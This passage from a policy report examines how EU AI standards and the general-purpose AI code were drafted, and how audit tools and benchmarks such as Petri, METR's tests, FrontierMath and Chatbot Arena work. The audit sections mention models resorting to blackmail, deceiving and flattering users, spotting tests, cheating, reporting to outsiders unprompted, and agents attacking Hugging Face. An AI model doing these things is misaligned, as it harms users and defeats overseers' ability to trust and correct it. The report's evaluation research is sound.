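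The fees are probably a smaller obstacle than the time. Experts usually pay for their own travel, and the work goes on for years. An official on one national committee said about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

The EU subsidises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards. If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, that pays for fewer than four people to cover every subject from machinery to AI.

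The national committees that vote have few members from civil society. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, only two of the 89 members were from civil society. More than half the members of the French, British and Dutch committees came from industry, and Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader has to present the position its national committee agreed on, so a Microsoft employee can't simply vote as the company wants. But the leader also helps decide that position, and usually has more time for the work than anyone else on the committee.

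### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Large American technology companies wanted to use it to meet the Act's quality management requirements, according to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. Companies that sell worldwide have a legitimate reason to want one standard everywhere, but these companies would have been complying with a text they had helped to write.

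The main problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 defined risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers harm to the people affected. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 500 qualified applicants a year, but few of them complain and the software saves its owner a lot of money. A company using the standard could treat this as a small risk, despite the harm to the applicants. The Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to decide what to keep. The Commission rejected the industry's preferred text before it had any legal force, whereas correcting the cigarette test took four decades.

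The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission had wanted all the standards finished in 2025, but by February 2026 it had not cited any of them in the Official Journal, and it told the Ombudsman it was concerned about the delay. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type. Legislators postponed them largely because companies did not yet have standards to follow. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

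Providers of high-risk systems therefore gained between 12 and 16 months without these duties. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that the largest companies had deliberately slowed the work. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would need better evidence than these suspicions. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would also have been quicker, so part of the delay came from rejecting the text those companies wanted.

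JTC 21 has since set strict time limits for dealing with comments on drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The limits should speed up the work, but they will be hardest on groups with only one or two people to read the drafts.

### The standards bodies' reply

CEN and CENELEC defended the process in a statement attached to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman. Their rules restrict working documents to the participating organisations, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said they had done more to inform the public than is customary for standards.

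The public enquiry is a safeguard, but it comes after the experts have settled most of the text. In the 1990s, the tobacco industry's research body similarly proposed to involve government laboratories only after it had settled its test method.

The Commission had better evidence that companies do not simply control JTC 21. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. If the final standards are inadequate, the Commission can refuse to cite them and write its own specifications.

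Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the EU to apply the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their participation secret, since publishing each expert's employer and clients would exclude nobody.

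Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint with the European Ombudsman, who found no maladministration 16 months later, on 25 November 2026. Experts kept drafting the standards in the meantime. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But the Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

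### How the experts drafted the code

The Commission appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs of the code's working groups in September 2024. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. About 1,000 people and organisations could comment.

Nine of the 13 chairs are credited on the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper with company employees and others suggested the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. That experience may raise questions about some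 of them, but outsiders can examine their backgrounds because their names are public.

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting (Euronews, 2025). By the third draft, the Commission was also planning workshops for civil society (European Commission, *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*). But Nemitz and Oueslati complained in June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

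Meeting the providers separately made sense because only a handful of companies would have to follow the safety chapter, and they knew whether its measures would work inside a real developer. The risk of capture is greatest late in the process, when a company can request a change and nobody else has time to respond. This resembles the one-sided process in Wagner's account of information capture.

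The two campaign groups also alleged that the organisations the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to Euronews, these were the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS. Such conflicts would matter even if the chairs were independent, because support staff can influence a text by deciding how to summarise a thousand people's comments.

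### What changed between the drafts

Because the chairs published their drafts, outsiders can see what changed, though not always who asked for it.

The first draft of the code included a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" for models that pose systemic risk, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. It named the EU's AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers. The final code still requires outside evaluators, but with two exemptions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer does not need them if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

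The exemptions narrowed the duty. The first is workable if it covers only minor updates to a model that outsiders have already tested, but a developer could interpret it to cover a model with new abilities. The second reflects a shortage of evaluators, though a developer that offers too little time or money can more easily claim that nobody suitable was available.

The final duty is stronger in another respect. The first draft's word "sufficient" was vague, while the final code gives evaluators access to such things as a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. Some in the industry had lobbied unsuccessfully against giving outsiders this much access and for the code to accept alternatives such as bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws.

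The duty did not weaken with every draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the third draft but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment than under the second.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that the third draft covered fewer risks than the first and seemed to have cut back protection for whistleblowers. Large-scale discrimination, for example, moved from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of further risks to consider. This weakened the duty to assess it, though a shorter mandatory list is more manageable, and tests for discrimination differ a lot from tests for help with biological weapons. Cutting whistleblower protection is harder to defend on practical grounds, because it takes a developer little effort to leave its staff free to report problems.

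The third draft dropped key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office a way to check whether a signatory was keeping each commitment. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs sharpened the reporting duties instead. A poor indicator can do harm, as the tar readings did, but reports written by developers are harder to compare, so this change probably weakened the code. By contrast, the draft's new model documentation form puts the necessary information in one place, which makes the documentation duty easier to meet without obviously reducing it.

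The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the four working groups, objected that the code's third draft required developers to disclose little more than contact details publicly. Regulators may still see the rest, but researchers and rival developers cannot point out mistakes in unpublished documents.

The Act requires developers to document how much energy a model uses, but the code makes an exception when the data are missing. The European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky argued in a complaint to the Ombudsman that this exception breaks the Act's binding text (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). A developer that rents its computers may not know the figure. It could ask for an estimate when it signs the rental contract, but the exception gives it less reason to do so.

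Some of the changes weakened the code, while its new form made it easier to follow and the duty on outside testing became narrower but more specific. Company influence alone does not easily explain this mix. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices, including the safety frameworks they had first written voluntarily. Relying on these practices would keep new costs low for developers that already had them, but it might also have been the only realistic starting point for a document the chairs had to finish in under a year.

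### Who signed, and why Meta's refusal matters

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. So did OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act.

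Meta had been complaining about the code of practice for months. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *AI Act* (2025), by the industry association CCIA Europe, calls the final text a disproportionate burden.

Meta's refusal to sign the code is modest evidence that the code is strict. Meta would have had little reason to reject a code that the largest companies had written to suit themselves. It had money, lawyers and its own safety framework, so it was not a small rival that the incumbents were trying to exclude. The evidence is only modest because companies have a reason to complain about any rule in the hope of weakening the next one. Meta also released open models, which are harder to control, so its interests differed from those of some signatories.

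### Which process gives better evidence of independence

Outsiders can scrutinize the drafting of the code of practice more easily than that of the technical standards. The code's chairs are named and do not represent the companies they consulted. Anyone who suspects that companies weakened the duty on outside testing can compare the drafts and see that the companies succeeded only in part. For JTC 21, the committee writing the standards, outsiders cannot establish whether most members work for industry.

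The standards have a stronger legal effect than the code but come from a more secretive process. This does not prove that they will be worse, since the Commission checks them more formally and JTC 21 did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter from April 2026, points out that the EU's highest court has required public access to finished harmonised standards but has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. A reader can therefore get the final standard without learning who asked for a particular sentence.

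A different weakness of the code is that AI changes faster than its text. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a permanent body of vetted independent researchers inside the EU's institutions to maintain the standards for testing general-purpose models. This body could revise a test when it no longer suits newer models, without waiting for new negotiations. It would still need developers' cooperation, but developers would not write the standards.

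### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Because the code gives no presumption of conformity, the Commission can use these powers to examine whether a signatory's safeguards work, not just whether the company completed the right documents.

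OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, just before the Commission's new powers began. The attack also happened during testing, and the Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market. The new powers may therefore be less useful against dangerous behaviour inside a developer than against a model that customers can already use.

In October, 15 months after the code's publication, the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry into Lagodinsky's complaint about energy data and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy consumption (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to change the code, so any change depends on the Commission, which approved the exception.

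## Audit software and benchmarks

The EU's code of practice requires developers, with exemptions, to let outside evaluators test their most capable models. The evaluators need software and tests, some of which come from the developers. Anthropic, for example, built Petri, an open-source tool that tests AI models for bad behaviour. Other instruments come from outside the companies, including Inspect, a testing framework from the British government, and METR's tests of how long a task an AI model can complete. These are the best evidence that outsiders can also build workable instruments. But two other outside projects, the FrontierMath benchmark and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, gave some large developers advantages that most of their rivals lacked.

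### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate work that researchers had been doing by hand. Someone who wanted to know whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals had to invent a company, write its emails, build the tools the model could use and read the transcripts. With Petri, most of this takes four steps:

1. The researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation to try. One built-in seed tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode.
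2. An AI model called the auditor turns the seed into a scene. It invents the user, writes the target's standing instructions and makes up the results of any tools, so nobody has to build a real email server.
3. The auditor talks to the target, the model under test, for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier message and try a different approach.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on as many as 38 dimensions, such as deception and flattery. It gives each a score from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that justify it.

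Researchers can then read the most worrying transcripts themselves. The current manual, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, estimates that a full run of more than 170 seeds takes a few hours and costs a significant amount in model fees.

### Choices in the scenarios and the rubric

A model's average score depends heavily on which seeds the builder includes. Suppose a model deceives people in half of the scenarios that give it a reason to, and never otherwise. If 20 of 181 seeds give it a reason, it deceives in 5.5 percent of conversations. If 60 do, the figure is 16.6 percent. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) calls this mix "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores only to compare models. But the mix also affects comparisons if one model tends to flatter users and another tends to take drastic action without permission.

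The built-in seeds also miss behaviour they were not written to find. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes an attempt to use Petri on models with planted hidden preferences. The researchers expected the default settings to under-report these preferences, so they wrote their own five seeds and changed the scoring, but kept the rest of the software. Outsiders can therefore correct for what the tool misses, but only if they already suspect it is missing something.

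The rubric also contains value judgements. In one experiment, Anthropic gave models routine work inside fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report it to outsiders. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current AI, which often misunderstands its situation. Some models reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean. A trade union or an environmental regulator might weigh the risk differently. Anthropic's choice did not favour its own product in this case, because Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest whistleblowing score of the seven models shown and GPT-5 had the lowest.

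The overall results were more favourable to Anthropic. Across 111 seeds and 14 models, its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. But an older Claude model was among the worst for flattery, and Anthropic warned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about being in a test, which made comparisons difficult.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, so an unrealistic tool favours models that are good at spotting tests. For the second version, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter for implausible scenes. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of a test by a median of 47 percent, reducing a possible advantage for Anthropic's own models.

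### Do judge models favour their relatives?

A Claude model that judges other Claude models may be too lenient. This is hard to measure because higher scores for Claude models may simply reflect better answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges rated the same models. Judges from four families of open models chose between pairs of answers in 9,312 trials. Models in the Qwen family received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4 percent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Every family received more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for human quality ratings did not reduce the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also much more predictable to that judge, which may explain part of the preference. The models were fairly old, though,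 and smaller than those that usually run Petri.

Newer models show a similar bias on some tasks but not on others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could check the judge's verdict. When GPT-5 judged code that had failed a test, it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. But it made few mistakes overall, judging 97 percent of the tests correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failed code but showed no significant bias towards itself when judging instruction-following or medical advice. On medical advice, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

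The evidence closest to Petri's task is reassuring. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), three judges scored about 450 transcripts of models under pressure to misbehave. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others on a five-point scale, but the OpenAI and Google judges also rated Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, the bias was 0.01 points. But this comparison can't detect a preference that all three judges share. In a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, *INFUSE* (2026) found a bias of 2.4 percentage points in an older OpenAI judge.

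Bias therefore depends on the judge and the task, and a lead as small as Sonnet 4.5's over GPT-5 should be measured with more than one judge. For the second version, Anthropic used judges from three companies, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. If each judge favoured its own company's models by 3 points, the average would still favour Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by 1 point each, while xAI, which had no judge, would gain nothing.

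AI judges may also be bad at value-laden questions, even when they are impartial. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments in November 2026, the models did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

With the third version, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes evaluation tools. Anthropic said this would keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that others would trust the results. Meridian Labs now works on Petri with a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

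Petri's new owner inherited many of the old choices. The tool has 38 scoring dimensions, the same number as at launch, and many users will probably keep the defaults. But anyone can read the rubric, replace it or choose a different judge. Critics of the cigarette test could also read its settings, but the Federal Trade Commission kept publishing the official figures. No regulator has yet made Petri's default scores official.

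Outsiders could probably have built Petri. Its eight named developers did much of the work through fellowship programmes, and they tested the first 14 models through the public interfaces that customers use. Anthropic paid for the work and had experience from auditing its own models, but the tool did not need any secret data.

### Inspect and its government builder

Britain's AI Security Institute built Inspect, software for running tests on AI models, and released it as open source in May 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets the model use tools inside a sealed environment, scores the answers and keeps a log, but it does not define good behaviour. Evaluators can run the same test on models from different companies and compare the results.

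Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, had earlier founded RStudio, which makes software for statisticians, and later founded Meridian Labs. The institute thus found the expertise it needed outside the AI developers. Other evaluators soon adopted Inspect. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". More than 240 people have contributed to the code.

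The British government gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023, but some of the work built on Inspect is cheap. A separate organisation, Arcadia Impact, maintains Inspect Evals, a library of more than 200 ready-made tests. It does so under contract to the institute, according to an online comment by Jay, who heads the library's technology and standards. A funding request on Manifund, a site for donating to research projects, gave the expected income from this contract as £53,000 for three months. At that rate, a year of maintenance would cost £212,000, less than many AI developers pay one senior researcher.

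Building Inspect did not require special access to models, but some of the institute's tests do. To find out what a model can do without its safeguards, the institute needs a version with them switched off, which only the developer can provide.

### METR's time-horizon tests

METR's best-known instrument measures how much human work a model can replace, which test scores usually don't show. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

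To calculate it, METR collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour one.

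The choice of tasks affects the result here too, although METR sells no models. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased its task set from 170 to 228 and moved the tests to Inspect. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The time horizon's doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so the new tasks made AI progress look faster. METR explained this and published the data, so anyone can redo the calculation with a different selection. It also disclosed that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

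Timing people is becoming more expensive. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each of 30 tasks of that length, it would spend $243,000. If the trend continued for a year, the tasks would have to be ten times as long, so the same exercise would cost $2.4 million and each attempt would take almost seven working weeks. AI cannot yet do the design work instead. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

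METR has had enough funding so far. A donor initiative provided about $17 million in 2024, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), and METR's *Updates* lists commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leadership. It accepts no money from AI companies and has stopped taking donations from employees of frontier developers, though its founder, Barnes, had earlier described such donations as acceptable within limits. Barnes also explained that METR competes with the developers for staff, so its work becomes more expensive as salaries at AI companies rise.

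### What outsiders still need from the companies

METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies it evaluates. This is less compromising than cash, but a company could still end it. Companies also decide how long a model stays available for outsiders to test. When METR changed its tasks in January, it recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

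METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, but only because Anthropic and OpenAI let it. Such dependence can influence an evaluator's methods even if nobody asks for a favourable result. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise, including the decision to offer participants a "silent exit option".

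Company material would also make audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested how well Petri's conversations passed for real use. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the average success rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. Cheating by the tested models did not change significantly, so the added realism did not overturn the earlier results. Outsiders can imitate some of this material, but they need the developer to provide the originals.

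Inspect and METR's tests show that people outside the AI developers have the skill to build such tests. Funding is harder for METR than for a government, but donors cover it for now. Neither METR nor a government can supply the models to be tested, but developers could provide them without also choosing the tests.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

A company can gain an advantage by paying for an instrument that an outsider builds. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models at the time solved about 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25 percent, and Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

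OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for about 50 solutions that Epoch AI held back for independent checks. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved.

Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake in not negotiating harder for the right to tell contributors about the partnership. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Such a promise is hard for outsiders to check, and a developer that keeps it can still benefit from seeing the problems. It can compare several versions of a model on them and release the best, or learn which areas of mathematics need more work.

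There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10 percent of the problems, less than OpenAI had announced. But OpenAI's result was for a different version that used more computing power, and the two sets of problems also differed. The gap is still a good reason to distrust a score that a developer calculates on a test it owns.

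Epoch AI has since become more open about its funding. In *Funders*, it promises to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, and it lists OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. It gives amounts for most donations but not for company contracts. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has contributed nearly $48 million since 2022, so Epoch AI could probably survive without OpenAI's money. Epoch AI and OpenAI worked together again in 2026 on an audit of FrontierMath's data and on a verifier for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

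The newer benchmark partly solves the access problem. It consists of questions that mathematicians have not answered, and software checks proposed solutions. Nobody has an answer key to give a company, though one that sees the questions early can still start sooner. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the pilot.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players. AI developers did not design the test, and no company could simply score its own models.

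*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that large companies had gained an advantage by testing unreleased models privately and choosing which to publish. Meta tested 27 variants in the months before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Many smaller developers did not know that they could test privately.

The site's data was also shared unequally. OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open models together had received about 30 percent. When Singh and colleagues replaced 70 percent of a model's training mixture with data from the site, its win rate on a separate test built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. A real developer would probably gain less, because it would already have other good training data.

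"The Leaderboard Illusion" also estimated the effect of choosing among private variants. In a simulation, a developer that tested ten variants and published the best could raise its score by roughly 100 points. To check this in practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart, and two variants of another, which scored 38 points apart.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that developers do nothing wrong by publishing the variant people like best. It said its public policy had described private testing since March 2024 and any developer could take part. It also rejected the simulation because it thought real differences between models had been mistaken for luck.

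That reply is partly right. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the site measures each with a standard error of 10. On average, the highest score will be about 63 points above the mean of all 27. About 57 of those points reflect a better model, and six are luck. If the variants were identical, the highest score would be about 20 points above their true level, all of it luck. In either case, new votes after release will gradually remove the lucky part.

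But the competition is still unfair. In the first example, the developer has used thousands of free votes to find a model 57 points better by the site's own standard, while a rival with one submission has to guess which version voters will prefer. Voters may also prefer qualities that matter little elsewhere. Meta's experimental chat version of Llama 4 ranked second, but the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

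After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena tightened its rules on how developers label customised models and published some of the votes. It later began labelling a model's score as provisional, until enough new votes arrived, if the developer had chosen that model from many private variants. It declined to publish scores for variants that the public can't use. Singh and colleagues had wanted those scores published because they would reveal how many attempts a company had made. They had also wanted a strict limit on the number of variants.

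Several of the critics also had an interest, because they worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. One of them was Sara Hooker, who also criticized compute thresholds. Other critics came from universities. The companies with the most private access were unlikely to complain, and as with the Barclay cigarette, a competitor helped to expose an advantage. This time the operators changed some of the rules within weeks.

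### The Epoch Capabilities Index and company versions of it

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI worked out the method with researchers at Google DeepMind and published it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

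A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 73 percent and one at 130 should score 27 percent. Models that share no benchmark can still appear on one scale, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

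The method has to combine different abilities into one number, so a model that is excellent at coding and mediocre at everything else can get the same score as an all-rounder. It also inherits the faults of the benchmarks it uses. These include FrontierMath, so a benchmark that OpenAI paid for and mostly owns contributes to the main outside measure of OpenAI's progress.

When a company computes its own version of the public index, as Anthropic did for the scores Kaplan compared with pretraining loss, it can include unreleased models and private tests. If those tests are harder, the company can see progress at the top of the scale that the public index might miss. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 170 should score 98.2 percent and one at 175 98.9 percent, a difference too small to measure reliably.

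But the company also chooses which tests to include, how much computing power each model may use and which results to publish. These choices matter more now that a safety threshold depends on the speed of progress. Suppose capability used to rise by 14 points a year. If one set of benchmarks now shows a rise of 27 points a year and another shows 29, progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.93 on the first set and 2.07 on the second, and only the second is a doubling. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave a much wider range, from 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

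Outsiders can check a company's index against Epoch AI's for released models that appear in both. If the two agree, the company's scores for unreleased models become more believable. The company could allow a stronger check by publishing each model's result on every benchmark, including private benchmarks. Anyone could then leave out a suspicious benchmark, refit the curve and see whether the acceleration remains.

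## Who chooses and pays AI auditors

A good test can still give a lenient result if the people running it depend on the company they are testing. Most plans for auditing AI developers would let each developer hire its own auditor from a government-approved list. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors in this way, researchers found that the auditors hid most violations. Most of the false reports disappeared when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

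### Private regulators with a government licence

The most developed plan comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They start from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them up to date. Industry has the skill, but nobody elected it to decide questions such as how much discrimination is acceptable.

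They propose that the government set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company the rule covers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but it could choose which and could switch. The government would keep checking the results and could suspend or revoke a licence. Besides auditing, the private regulators could write rules and, with the government's permission, collect fines.

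For facial recognition, one private regulator might check that the training data represent every group, while another runs statistical tests on the finished system and a third asks a panel of citizens to judge test cases. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusted, and a regulator could hold licences in several countries. A company could then enter many markets without satisfying a different regulator in each.

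The licence is supposed to stop private regulators from competing on leniency by requiring them all to achieve the same outcome, so that they compete only on cost and efficiency. This works only if the government can observe the outcome. Hadfield and Clark's frontier AI example is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, which is harder to measure than the number of car accidents. They propose a group of experts who would license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse. The experts would also decide what counts as high confidence. The government would then be judging technical methods, which the proposal assumes it does badly.

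Private regulators would also do little to reduce the number of organisations a government has to watch at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But only six companies have signed the White House accord on AI, which calls for outside auditors. If a government licensed five private regulators for those six companies, it would have almost as many organisations to watch as before.

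Clark worked at OpenAI when the pair released the first version of the proposal in December 2019, so an employee of a frontier developer helped design it from the start. The proposal would not obviously suit OpenAI, because developers would have to pay for outside testing and would lose control over what counts as a pass. The part that suits developers best is the right to choose and switch regulators.

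### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed letting developers opt in to oversight by a private body, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed when a customer misused a developer's model could not sue the developer for damages. This protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law. The government could authorise any number of private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

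A voluntary scheme limits the damage a bad private regulator can do, because developers can leave. Ball also promises safeguards against a race to the bottom. But protection from lawsuits makes a lenient certificate much more valuable. Suppose a developer without a certificate expects to pay $30 million a year in damages for misuse, and two certifiers each charge $2 million a year. The strict one demands safeguards that cost $15 million a year, while the lenient one demands safeguards that cost $3 million. The developer gains $13 million a year from the strict certificate and $25 million from the lenient one. Even if the strict certifier charged nothing, the developer would gain only $15 million from its certificate and would choose the lenient one.

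Anthropic opposes this exchange. Its June 2026 framework for federal law states that compliance should not itself give a company immunity or a safe harbour from state liability law (Anthropic, 2026). This position goes against a developer's narrow financial interest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk reports. However, Anthropic wants "governments and industry" to set the standards for evaluators, so AI companies would help write the rules for those who examine them.

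### From proposal to law

Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned the voluntary idea into model legislation. Fathom calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, describes how far the idea has got.

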